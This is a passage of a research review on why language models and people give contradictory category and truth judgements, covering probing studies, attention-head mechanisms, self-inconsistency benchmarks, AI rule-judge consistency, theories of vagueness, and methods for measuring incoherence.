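| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes were perfect in all six base models, but only two of the models gave matching answers. OLMo 2 scored a true statement above a false one about 71 per cent of the time, and Apertus did so about 27 per cent of the time, well below chance. Both answered "False" to almost every negated statement. Moving the threshold between "True" and "False" would not make Apertus's answers accurate, because it usually scored false statements higher than true ones. The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models seldom answered "True" or "False".

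Another probe, which Laubrock trained on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied to negated ones, suggests what went wrong. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it generally scored false negated statements as truer than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which makes "Bokaro is not in India" look true. The bound on how much answers to nearby inputs can differ would lead to the same mistake if adding "not" moves the representation only slightly. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Laubrock did not check whether the models' answers followed this probe on individual statements.

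Post-training greatly improved the answers of the four models that had done badly. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers published versions from each stage, the improvement came during supervised fine-tuning. Probe scores were already perfect before post-training and stayed at or near the maximum afterwards. The misreading view predicts this pattern.

On a set of statements about miscellaneous facts, by comparison, the probes were far from perfect, and the base models' answers were often not much worse. In OLMo 2, for example, the probe had a d′ of 2.15 and the answers 1.79. Post-training changed these answers only slightly in most of the models. It helped most where a probe did better than the model's answers, and it could do little where the model lacked the facts.

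### Where the repair took place

A language model keeps a separate representation for each piece of the prompt and updates it at every layer. The answer comes from the representation at the last position, which can draw on all the earlier ones. To locate the repair made by fine-tuning, Laubrock copied representations at chosen layers and positions from the fine-tuned model into the base model, then measured the answers again.

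At layer 16 of 32, copying only the representations at the positions after the statement was enough. On 300 of the pairs, this raised d′ from 0.63 to 3.26 in OLMo 2. In Apertus, it raised d′ from −0.87 to 4.15, the maximum for 300 pairs.

If fine-tuning had changed only how the model reads its representation of a statement, copying that representation from the fine-tuned model into the base model should have made no difference. Laubrock tried this at different layers, and it transferred at most 23 per cent of the repair in Apertus and at most 19 and 45 per cent in the two Gemma models. But in OLMo 2, copying it at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent, although every other position and all the later layers still belonged to the base model. So the base model could read a negated statement quite well once it had a good representation of one.

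"Represented but misread" therefore fairly describes Apertus but is only partly true of OLMo 2. The probe found the truth in OLMo 2's representations at the last position, but in a form that the model's later layers hardly used. Much of the error arose earlier, in how the model represented the statement.

### Judging who wrote a text

Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgement. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written German texts, using 300 chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Probes separated the human texts from the AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' answers were mostly close to chance and often below it. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average.

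One possible reason is the training data. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning conversations for OLMo 2 and a sample of those for Apertus. In both, he found many requests to judge whether statements were true or false (2,685 for OLMo 2), but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The search matched patterns of words, so it may have missed some requests.

The probes could have succeeded on authorship even if the models had never formed a judgement about it, because the clues are in the words. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the typical probe. A probe on the models' input, before the network had processed it, reached 1.48. Any representation that preserves the words also preserves these clues, and a probe with enough labelled examples can learn to use them.

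The models also had no single internal mark of AI authorship that the readout could have lost. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chats, it tended to rank human writing as more AI-like than AI writing, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. This may be because features that indicate AI authorship in a newspaper article are typical of human writing in a chat.

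Laubrock then tried to teach the base version of OLMo 2 to use these clues. Laubrock trained every copy of the model on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some copies also on 1,994 authorship judgements about German news articles.

| Texts | No authorship judgements | Random labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
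| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the first two kinds of text but pushed them below chance on the chats, although a probe trained on chats still reached 1.32 in the same models. Across individual messages, the answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a news probe that Laubrock had fitted to the base model, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. Classifiers using only the text's words or letters predicted the answers less well. These results are better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, because they show that training made the answers depend on something the base model already represented. They also show that a readout can be right for one kind of text and wrong for another.

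### Calibration, and whether models use what probes find

An earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), compared probes with answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate than the answers in every comparison. For GPT-J, the difference was less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions, but on a set of true and false claims the answers were right 50.4 per cent of the time and the probe 71.0 per cent.

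Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. The probes came close to this, while the models often gave confident wrong answers to questions on which the probes were uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only for the true and false claims.

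Calibration cannot explain the difference between Apertus's d′ values of −0.88 and 4.54, because making a model's answers more or less confident does not change their order.

Liu and colleagues also found that the answers contained information the probe missed. On some questions the model answered correctly with high confidence while the probe's confidence was low. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases, and raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions from 88.6 to 90.5 per cent. If the readout only damaged a judgement that the probe had recovered intact, including the answers should not have improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from different routes to a prediction, which is closer to the patchwork view. However, the probes were linear, and a more flexible classifier might have recovered the missing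 information.

Probes also have an unfair advantage, because they learn from labelled examples and the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two of the sets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

The most serious objection to this evidence is that a model may not use the information that a probe finds. Both papers acknowledge it, and Laubrock tried to address it by shifting the representation at the last position along the direction that separates true negated statements from false ones. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this moved the answers the right way by more than shifts in other directions did, but in the base versions it had no reliable effect. Laubrock treats this only as a check on the other results, but it suggests that the truth of a negated statement can be present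 in a model and have little influence on its answers. If so, saying that the readout "loses" the judgement may mean only that someone could train a better readout.

### Checking that a banana is yellow

Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude, defends the patchwork view. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports an MIT Technology Review interview in which he compared a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. It makes no sense to ask which food the book really prefers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected mechanism to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

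In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to the claim that a banana is yellow, and then to the claim that it is red. Some attention heads, which they called concordance heads, responded when the colour suited the fruit, and others, which they called discordance heads, responded when it did not. The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

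An attention head scores earlier words with the same formula as the learned similarity measure xᵀWy. The concordance heads gave "banana" and "yellow" a high score and "banana" and "red" a low one, and the discordance heads did the reverse. So this model seems to check a fact by testing how well two representations match.

Kamath and colleagues confirmed that these heads affect the answer. Weakening "yellow" and adding "red" in the heads' input changed the answer from yes to no. Amplifying a single head's output could also reverse the answer. Changing a no to a yes took a stronger intervention, perhaps because several heads each check a different aspect of a claim and every check must pass. The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model computed the answer first.

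The researchers call their conclusion preliminary. They traced how the model checks a colour that the user supplies, but not how it names one unprompted. The two processes might still rely on the same stored facts about bananas, so the experiment does not show that they are unconnected.

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, compared how four small open models compute simple sums with how they check them. They gave the models short worked problems, some with a mistake such as 5 + 8 = 16, and traced which parts of the network detected it. The checking took place in the middle layers and relied on attention heads that test whether the numbers in the solution match on the surface. The models computed the sums mostly in higher layers, so they checked the answer before they had fully computed it.

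When Bertolazzi and colleagues fed representations from the higher layers back into the lower ones, the models became much better at detecting mistakes. This supports part of each view. Computing and checking were separate processes, as the patchwork view holds, but the network also contained information that would have corrected the check if it had arrived earlier.

### Defining a concept and applying it

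Separate processes could also explain why a model can define a concept and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models for this failure, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now superseded.

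The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested how the models used the concepts they had defined correctly. When the models had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, about 28 per cent of their answers were wrong, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is what guessing would give. The models failed 40 per cent of the time both when they had to produce an example that met certain conditions and when they had to edit something so that it did or did not fit the concept.

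Mancoridis and colleagues named these failures after Potemkin villages, which had impressive fronts with nothing behind them. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then answered that they did not rhyme.

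A correct definition followed by a wrong classification is not always a contradiction. A person can define a sonnet correctly and still miscount the syllables in a line. The researchers gave examples of mistakes they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but people's scores on the same tasks would be stronger evidence.

The paper's self-check is a better test of contradiction. Each model produced an intended example or non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it was an example. An incoherence score of 0 means that the model always agreed with itself, and 1 means that it agreed no more often than it would by guessing. The seven models that took both tests scored between 0.02 and 0.64.

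| Model | Classification failures | Incoherence in the self-check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted their own answers in almost a third of cases. But DeepSeek-R1 misclassified nearly as many of the researchers' examples and almost never contradicted itself. It may have had a settled but mistaken version of some concepts, or its own examples may have been so clear that they were easy to judge.

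The researchers also had each model write new questions about a concept, answer them and then grade the answers. A Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong. Across nine models, the failure rate was 0.62 on the same scale, where guessing would score 1. Some of the answers they graded were deliberately wrong, so this figure includes failures to spot a mistake as well as self-contradictions.

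o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.66 on this test but only 0.03 on the self-check. Whether a model looks settled therefore depends heavily on what the researchers ask it to judge.

### The same rule alone and in a list

Newer models also contradict themselves across conversations. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, as judges of whether AI assistants had followed written rules. They used 57 rules they had simplified from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and 500 scenarios, such as a user's question and an assistant's reply.

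In one kind of call, a judge saw all 57 rules, gave a verdict on each and then gave an overall verdict. In the other, it saw one rule by itself, apart from any general rules about how to read the set and any rules that it referred to. Liao and colleagues counted "yes, this breaks the rule" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. Breaking any rule breaks the set, so a judge is consistent only if

overall verdict = highest verdict on any single rule

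Within a single call, the judges almost always met this condition. But their overall verdicts conflicted with their verdicts from separate calls in roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the judge. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, it decided that the assistant had broken it, but it found no violation when given all the rules together.

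Random variation cannot explain these results, because nearly all the changes were in the same direction. Judges were more lenient with a rule when it appeared among others, and the change was statistically significant for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, depending on the judge. Many of the largest changes were for rules about style, such as being warm or concise, but the judges were also more lenient with some of OpenAI's highest-ranked rules, including one about trying to prevent imminent harm.

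The conflicts became more common as the set grew, from roughly 10 to 30 per cent of scenarios with two rules to 40 to 80 per cent with 57. Some of that growth is simple arithmetic. Suppose a judge finds no violation overall, but each of K rules has an independent 2 per cent chance of a "yes" in its separate call. The chance of at least one conflict is

1 − 0.98ᴷ

which is 4 per cent for two rules and 68 per cent for 57. So the total can rise steeply even if the judge treats each individual rule no differently in a long list than in a short one.

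The agreement within a call shows that the judges can combine verdicts correctly, so the conflicts must come from the verdicts on individual rules. The agreement also fits the idea that a model forms a judgement as it writes and then sticks to it, since the text it reads includes its earlier verdicts from the same call but not those from previous calls.

Liao and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to make the judges go through the rules one by one before giving an overall verdict. This led to fewer conflicts than other prompts did for Olmo 3 32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, but more for Muse Glimmer 30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Without this instruction, Gemma usually checked only the rules that seemed most likely to apply, while Olmo sometimes focused too much on one rule and overlooked the rest.

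Training worked better. The researchers used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO to reward Gemma when its overall verdict matched what its verdicts on single rules implied. The share of new scenarios with a conflict fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4 per cent of its overall verdicts but only 3.7 per cent of its verdicts on single rules, and it did not give the same answer every time. It also reasoned for longer, using about 2,200 tokens on average instead of 1,600.

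Liao and colleagues trained the model's overall verdicts to match its separate ones, but they chose that target themselves and say that the reverse would be equally valid. The experiment shows that training can bring the two closer together, but it doesn't show that either was the model's underlying judgement.

The third remedy was to rewrite the rules and keep the same judge. In an automated process called RuleForge, one agent revises the rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for scenarios that are still unclear. Gemma acted as both agents and as the judge. The two most promising revisions out of ten made the verdicts consistent in 17.8 and 21.4 per cent of new scenarios where they had conflicted before, and created new conflicts in only 4.0 per cent. Both added guidance on which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. This suggests that some of the conflicts arose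 because the original rules did not specify how they fit together. Lawyers often read a rule in the light of those around it, so not every changed verdict is a mistake.

### A test that would separate the two views

The conflicts between calls seem to strongly support the patchwork view, but they could also fit the misreading view if the model reaches the same judgement each time and the other rules interfere with the readout. Researchers cannot settle this from answers alone. They would need to change one part of a representation and see how that affects several answers at once.

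Researchers could ask a model whether a car seat is furniture as a yes-or-no question, as a statement to judge true or false, as a negated statement, and as a choice from a list. Using only the yes-or-no question, they would look for the part of the representation that seems to hold the judgement, then replace it with the corresponding part for a wardrobe. If one judgement lies behind all the answers, the model should now treat the car seat as furniture in every version. If the model uses a separate mechanism for each version, only the yes-or-no answer should change.

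The replacement must not turn the car seat into a wardrobe altogether, because then every answer would change on either view. Researchers could check this by testing whether the answer to an unrelated question, such as whether people sit on a car seat, stays the same.

Laubrock's results suggest what such a test might find. In the base version of Apertus, the probe trained on the truth of plain statements classified negated ones the wrong way round. After fine-tuning, it classified them correctly, with a d′ of 3.05. In OLMo 2, d′ rose only to 0.69. If these probes reflect what the models use, fine-tuning led Apertus to represent truth in much the same way for both kinds of statement, but did so only partly in OLMo 2. Whether one judgement lies behind a model's answers may therefore depend on the model and its training.

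If the test showed separate machinery, the next step would be to feed the result of one computation into another, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did with sums. If this corrected the wrong answer, the model had the correct judgement but could not use it for that question. If the second computation received the result and the answer stayed wrong, better access to that result would not be enough to remove the contradiction.

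## The view that many of these contradictions are not mistakes

Answers contradict each other only on a particular reading of the questions. If a tester reads "chairs are furniture" more strictly than the person or model answering meant it, the mistake is in the test. The explanations so far instead attribute contradictions to a fault in the person or model.

### What "chairs are furniture" means

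People agree that fruit grows on trees and that vehicles have wheels, even though they know that strawberries don't grow on trees and hovercraft don't have wheels. Nobody calls this a contradiction, because the sentences describe what is typical. Hampton argued that "chairs are furniture" works the same way. If it means that chairs are typically furniture, a car seat is an exception, like a strawberry, and all three of the students' answers can be true. For example, if 95 per cent of chairs are furniture, the other 5 per cent could include every car seat.

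This reading doesn't fit every sentence the students accepted. Seventeen of 22 agreed that birds are pets, although most birds are wild. Perhaps they meant only that birds are one of the kinds of animal people keep. That claim is even weaker than "birds are typically pets", and it is consistent with vultures not being pets.

Hampton also considered whether some of the answers were metaphors. A rocky ledge on a cliff, for example, may be a "shelf" only in a manner of speaking. Hampton's check for double meanings also applies to metaphors. The results for the ledge fit this explanation, since four of 15 students said it was neither a shelf nor furniture and none said it was both. The results for the deckchair don't fit it, since 13 of 20 students called it both a chair and furniture, seven called it a chair but not furniture, and nobody called it neither.

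The obvious way to test this view is to show students the counterexamples and then ask them whether *all* chairs are furniture. Hampton expected that most would say no, but he didn't run the test.

The same doubt applies to the language models that were given only the statement "garden tools are daxable", because a model that answered that hoses are not daxable could have been treating them as an exception.

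### The heap

Vague words give another reason to doubt the tests. In the fourth century BCE, Eubulides of Miletus posed the paradox of the heap, or sorites paradox. It seems true that 100,000 grains of wheat make a heap, and that removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. But applying the second statement 100,000 times leads to the conclusion that zero grains make a heap, which is plainly false. Most people's beliefs about heaps therefore appear to be contradictory.

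Counting the grains doesn't settle whether a borderline pile is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with two heads who loses one of them. We can know everything about what happened to him and still be unable to say whether he has been decapitated. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness in these terms in 1902. According to the encyclopedia, he attributed the uncertainty to speakers' unsettled habits of language rather than to ignorance.

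One response to the paradox is that truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1, with these rules:

truth(not A) = 1 − truth(A)

truth(A and B) = the lower of truth(A) and truth(B)

Each step down from the heap is then almost completely true, but the small losses add up over 100,000 steps. If "he is tall" is 0.5 true of a man of middling height, "he is not tall" is also 0.5 true, and so is "he is tall and not tall". The probability of "tall and not tall", however, must be 0, so a test that treated the three degrees of truth as probabilities would wrongly report incoherence.

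Another response adds a third value, "undecided", to true and false. Alxatib and Pelletier point out a difficulty with this in *The Psychology of Vagueness*. When "he is tall" is undecided, "he is not tall" is undecided too. If "if he is tall, he is tall" still counts as true, then "if he is tall, he is not tall" must also count as true, because both parts are again undecided. The alternative is to accept that "if he is tall, he is tall" is not always true.

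Supervaluation keeps the truths of ordinary logic by considering every acceptable way of drawing the line. Suppose the acceptable minimum heights for a tall man are 177, 180 and 182 cm. The statement "he is tall" is true of a man of 185 cm, who meets all three minimums, and false of a man of 170 cm, who meets none. It is neither true nor false of a man of 179 cm, who meets only one. But "he is tall or not tall" is still true of him, because it holds wherever we draw the line. The heap argument fails because, wherever we draw the line between heaps and non-heaps, some particular grain makes the difference, although which grain it is depends on the line. Critics object that the range of acceptable lines must itself be vague.

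If a judge uses "no" to mean "that isn't true", all three responses allow the judge to deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. A yes-or-no test records this as a contradiction. On the rival epistemic view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, but nobody can know what it is. One of the two denials must then be wrong.

### Tall and not tall

To test what people say about borderline cases, Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 students in Canada a police line-up of five men between 5'4" and 6'6" and asked them to mark four statements about each man as true, false or "can't tell". These are the answers about the man who was 5'11" (180 cm).

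| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted "tall and not tall" than rejected it. Acceptance fell for the shorter and taller men, so the students were not just agreeing with anything they read. Sixteen students called both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" false, yet 11 of them accepted "he is tall and not tall". By the rules of probability this is a serious error, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

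Alxatib and Pelletier argue that these students were using "tall" in two ways. In the strong sense, a man is tall only if he is tall on every acceptable line, while in the weak sense one such line is enough. Listeners normally choose the strong sense because it is more informative, so they deny both that a borderline man is tall and that he is not tall. But nobody could be both tall and not tall in the strong sense, so listeners interpret "tall and not tall" in the weak sense, where it describes exactly the borderline cases.

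This theory explains the 11 students well, but they were a minority of the 34 who accepted the conjunction. Nineteen of the 34 had called one part true and the other false, which the theory does not predict for a borderline man. The theory also gives "both" and "neither" the same meaning, so it doesn't explain why more students accepted "neither".

Supporters of the epistemic view can point to an earlier experiment, which Alxatib and Pelletier re-examine, in which Bonini and colleagues asked 652 Italian students about the limits of vague words. In one version, the students on average put the minimum height for a tall man at 178.3 cm and the maximum height for a man who was not tall at 167.2 cm. Bonini and colleagues thought people know there is an exact line but leave a gap because they would rather say too little than say something false. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that cautious people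 would have chosen "can't tell" more often and would hardly have accepted "tall and not tall".

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, used a finer scale, from 1 for "disagree" to 7 for "agree". He showed 149 American students seven pairs of shapes, ranging from a circle far from a square to a circle touching it. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for all seven pairs. As the circle got closer, agreement rose and then fell for 76 students, and only 14 gave every pair the lowest rating.

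Many students agreed strongly with the contradiction for at least one pair. Students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. But they disagreed about which pair was the borderline one, so the highest average rating for any one pair was only 4.1, close to the middle of the scale. Taken alone, that average seems to fit degrees of truth, under which a contradiction can never be more than half true.

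Some students rated the sentence "The circle both is and isn't near the square", and they agreed with it about as much as students agreed with the version that repeats "near the square". This is evidence against the idea that "near" changed its meaning halfway through the longer version, as "you" does in "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you" if the speaker turns to someone else in the middle. Ripley thinks a subtler shift is still possible, in which people judge each half of the sentence by a different standard without the words changing their meaning. The other explanation he finds plausible is that some contradictions really are true of borderline cases. On either explanation, the students were not confused. Two further studies listed in the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University also found that many people accept such sentences.

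### Mint, and quantum probability

Some researchers think the fault lies in the probability rules the tests use. In Hampton's data on pairs of categories, mint scored 0.87 for membership of "food", 0.81 for "plant" and 0.90 for "food and plant". The conjunction rule requires the last figure to be between 0.68 and 0.81. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Context and Interference Effects in the Combinations of Natural Concepts* that no ordinary probability model can represent such judgements, and they propose the rules of quantum theory instead.

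Aerts and colleagues have another reason for using quantum probability, besides the poor fit of ordinary probability. In their 2018 overview, they argue that ordinary probability describes ignorance of existing facts, whereas quantum probability can also describe answers that the act of asking helps to create. In their example, if 21 of 100 people say that they smoke, the survey has uncovered something that was already the case. If 31 of 100 say that they favour nuclear energy, some of them probably had no opinion until they were asked.

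In the simplest quantum model of a conjunction, the score is the average of the two separate scores plus a term called interference:

score(A and B) = ½ × [score(A) + score(B)] + interference

The average for mint is 0.84, so an interference of 0.06 gives the observed 0.90. But the other two scores don't determine that 0.06. The quantum rules allow any interference from about −0.16 to 0.16, so the model could have fitted any score for "food and plant" from 0.68 to almost 1. A model this flexible may fit the data without explaining them. Aerts and colleagues reply that their models follow from a general theory, and that its success with many data sets supports it. Predicting the interference for new items before collecting the answers would be more convincing.

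*A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness* (Blutner, Pothos and Bruza, 2013) gives a better motivated case for the quantum approach. It starts with an ordinary probability model based on Alxatib and Pelletier's two senses of "tall", and adds interference only when that model fits the line-up answers imperfectly. But Égré derives the acceptance of "tall and not tall" without quantum rules, by assuming that people perceive height with some random error and shift their criterion for "tall". If a word's criterion changes between questions, the conjunction rule doesn't apply, because the answers are no longer about the same two categories.

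The answers about mint are mistaken because anything that is both a food and a plant is a plant. A quantum model describes how people reach those answers, and even a perfect description would not make them correct.

### Purposes and surrounding rules

Whether something belongs to a category can depend on why someone is asking. A television may count as furniture for a person designing a living room but not for one planning the electrical sockets. If two questions suggest different purposes, opposite answers can both be right.

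Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested whether most disagreement about borderline items arises because people imagine different purposes for the sorting. Sixty students in Chicago sorted items into eight categories. One group received no context, another a practical purpose such as organizing a library index, and the third a technical purpose such as drafting regulations. Stating a purpose should have reduced disagreement if this explanation were right, but it made almost no difference. The share of answers that went against the majority was 18.6 per cent with no context, 17.1 per cent with a practical purpose and 18.0 per cent with a technical one. Nor did a stated purpose make students more likely to repeat their own answers a few weeks later.

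The exceptions were furniture and tools when the practical purpose was building a stock database for a department store. Students were then less likely to count electrical appliances as furniture, apparently because shops sell them in a different department. So a familiar setting can legitimately change an answer, but the lack of a stated purpose does not explain most of the instability.

Surrounding text can also change what a category covers. A park rule against "cars, lorries and other vehicles" probably doesn't cover prams, although a rule against "vehicles" might. The AI judges that were more lenient with a rule when they saw it among 56 others may sometimes have been reading it in context, as lawyers do. That justifies the leniency only if the other rules affect its meaning, for instance by making an exception.

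### One confident answer to an open question

If a question has several reasonable answers, a model that gives different ones on different occasions may never be wrong. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this does not make its behaviour acceptable. They object that a language model often chooses one reading of an open term and presents it as the only one, which they call ambiguity collapse.

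Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this view both to words with several meanings and to vague words. "Harmful" is both, because it can refer to physical, emotional or other kinds of harm, and each kind has borderline cases. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that state law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but someone who gets only a yes or a no wouldn't learn that from the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that briefly explaining why the case is doubtful may be more useful. People also have to decide how vague terms apply, but when a court does this, it gives its reasons and the losing side can appeal.

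On this view, passing a consistency test is not always a good sign. In a study that Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss, a panel of models disagreed in 85 per cent of scenarios about what counted as benefiting humanity. The researchers who ran the study saw this as inconsistency to remove by refining the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as reasonable moral disagreement, and would be more worried if the models all agreed, because users might then think that the question had only one answer. Similarly, a model that always classified the Bible the same way would pass a consistency test, but its users would see no sign that the classification was open to doubt.

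The paper relies on examples and does not measure how often models give one definite answer to an ambiguous question. People who insist on a yes or no are also partly at fault, and many tests in this field require one. But a model that has room to explain its answer and still confidently answers yes one day and no the next misleads its user both times.

### Which contradictions the view excuses

If the question leaves out "all" and "every", "chairs are furniture" can mean that chairs are typically furniture. Someone who reads it that way can agree with it, agree that a car seat is a chair, and still deny that a car seat is furniture without contradiction. These answers are contradictory if the person accepts that *every* chair is furniture.

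Vagueness can justify denying both a statement and its negation, but only in borderline cases. Whether Bokaro is in China has a definite answer, so the models that answered "False" to nearly every negated statement about cities were making mistakes. Vagueness also can't justify giving both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.8, because even degrees of truth must add up to 1 for the two. People seldom accept both, too. Only 3.9 per cent of Alxatib and Pelletier's students marked both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" as true of the borderline man, while 21 per cent marked both as false.

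Listeners switch to a weaker sense of "tall" because nothing could be tall and not tall in the strong sense. This explanation doesn't extend easily to other conjunctions. Plenty of things are clearly both pets and birds, so the student who denied that a mynah is a bird but accepted it as "a pet which is also a bird" didn't have that reason to use a weaker sense of "bird".

Changes in an answer are hardest to defend when irrelevant wording causes them. "A tool which is also a weapon" and "a weapon which is also a tool" cover the same objects, however vague the two words are. A judge may reasonably include or exclude a borderline object, but reversing the order of the words is no reason to change that decision.

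## How contradictions in a model's category judgements are measured

To test whether a language model gives contradictory answers about car seats, researchers have to ask whether *every* chair is furniture, because "chairs are furniture" allows exceptions such as car seats. They also have to choose the items, the rule, the answer format and the number of repeats, each of which can change the result.

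### Items and rules

A test needs both clear and borderline items, because vagueness can't excuse a contradiction about a clear item, and borderline items show whether doubt makes contradictions more common. Psychologists already have ratings for many items. Shani and colleagues used the *Natural categories* data, which contain ratings of 449 items in 18 categories for typicality and for how certain people were about membership. In these data, a dress is typical clothing and a sticking plaster is much less typical.

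However, an item that is borderline for people may be clear for a model. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) notes that earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between models' and people's typicality judgements. Researchers can instead ask the model each membership question many times and pick the items on which its answers split. They then need new answers for the test itself, because some of those splits will have occurred by chance.

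The choice of rule matters because a model that always answers "yes" never breaks inclusion or transitivity, which forbid only a "no" in a particular place. The negation rule catches such a model, but it also catches one that rejects both a statement and its opposite merely because it leans towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a lean towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree with whatever statement they are asked about.

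Researchers can avoid the word "not" by describing both possibilities positively. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, used pairs such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue" in invented worlds where exactly one of the two had to be true. Three small open models still gave the paired statements probabilities that did not add up to 1. The gap was two to ten times as large as the change in probability when the researchers reworded a statement without altering its meaning.

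### Forms of answer

A yes-or-no answer is easy to score, but it doesn't show the degree of belief behind it and can depend heavily on the question's wording. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compared the labels that models chose with the judgements they expressed in free sentences. Changing the term in the question, for example from "wrong" to "right", changed 27 per cent of the labels but only 8 per cent of the free-sentence judgements.

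Token probabilities reveal the degree, but they may be incoherent before anyone asks about categories. The probability of two neighbouring words should be the same whichever word comes first in the calculation:

P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) calculated both sides for a range of older models and found that none was consistent. Among models that write text from left to right, the larger ones had larger discrepancies.

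A stated probability is closer to what a user would see, but it is a different measurement, as the two sets of results for Qwen3.8-27B showed.

If researchers ask all the questions in one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers and stick to them, as the AI judges did when they checked all the rules in one call. Separate conversations better test whether the judgements agree when the model can't see its earlier answers.

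### Subtracting instability

Suppose that three borderline questions are so doubtful that a model answers each of them yes half the time, at random. The pattern yes-yes-no then has a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

so 12.5 per cent of the triples look like the students' answers about the car seat, although the model has no stable opinions that could contradict each other. If a researcher found the pattern in 20 per cent of such triples, only the other 7.5 points would need a different explanation.

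Asking each question many times can show whether a model's contradictions could come from switching between sets of answers that are each consistent. The test applies the transitivity rule for probabilities to the shares of yes answers. The share for the conclusion must be at least the sum of the two premises' shares minus 1. If all three shares are 0.5, they satisfy the rule, and the contradictions could arise simply because the model uses different consistent sets of answers at different times. If the premises' shares are 0.95 and 0.9, the conclusion's share must be at least 0.85, so no mixture of consistent sets of answers could produce a share of 0.1.

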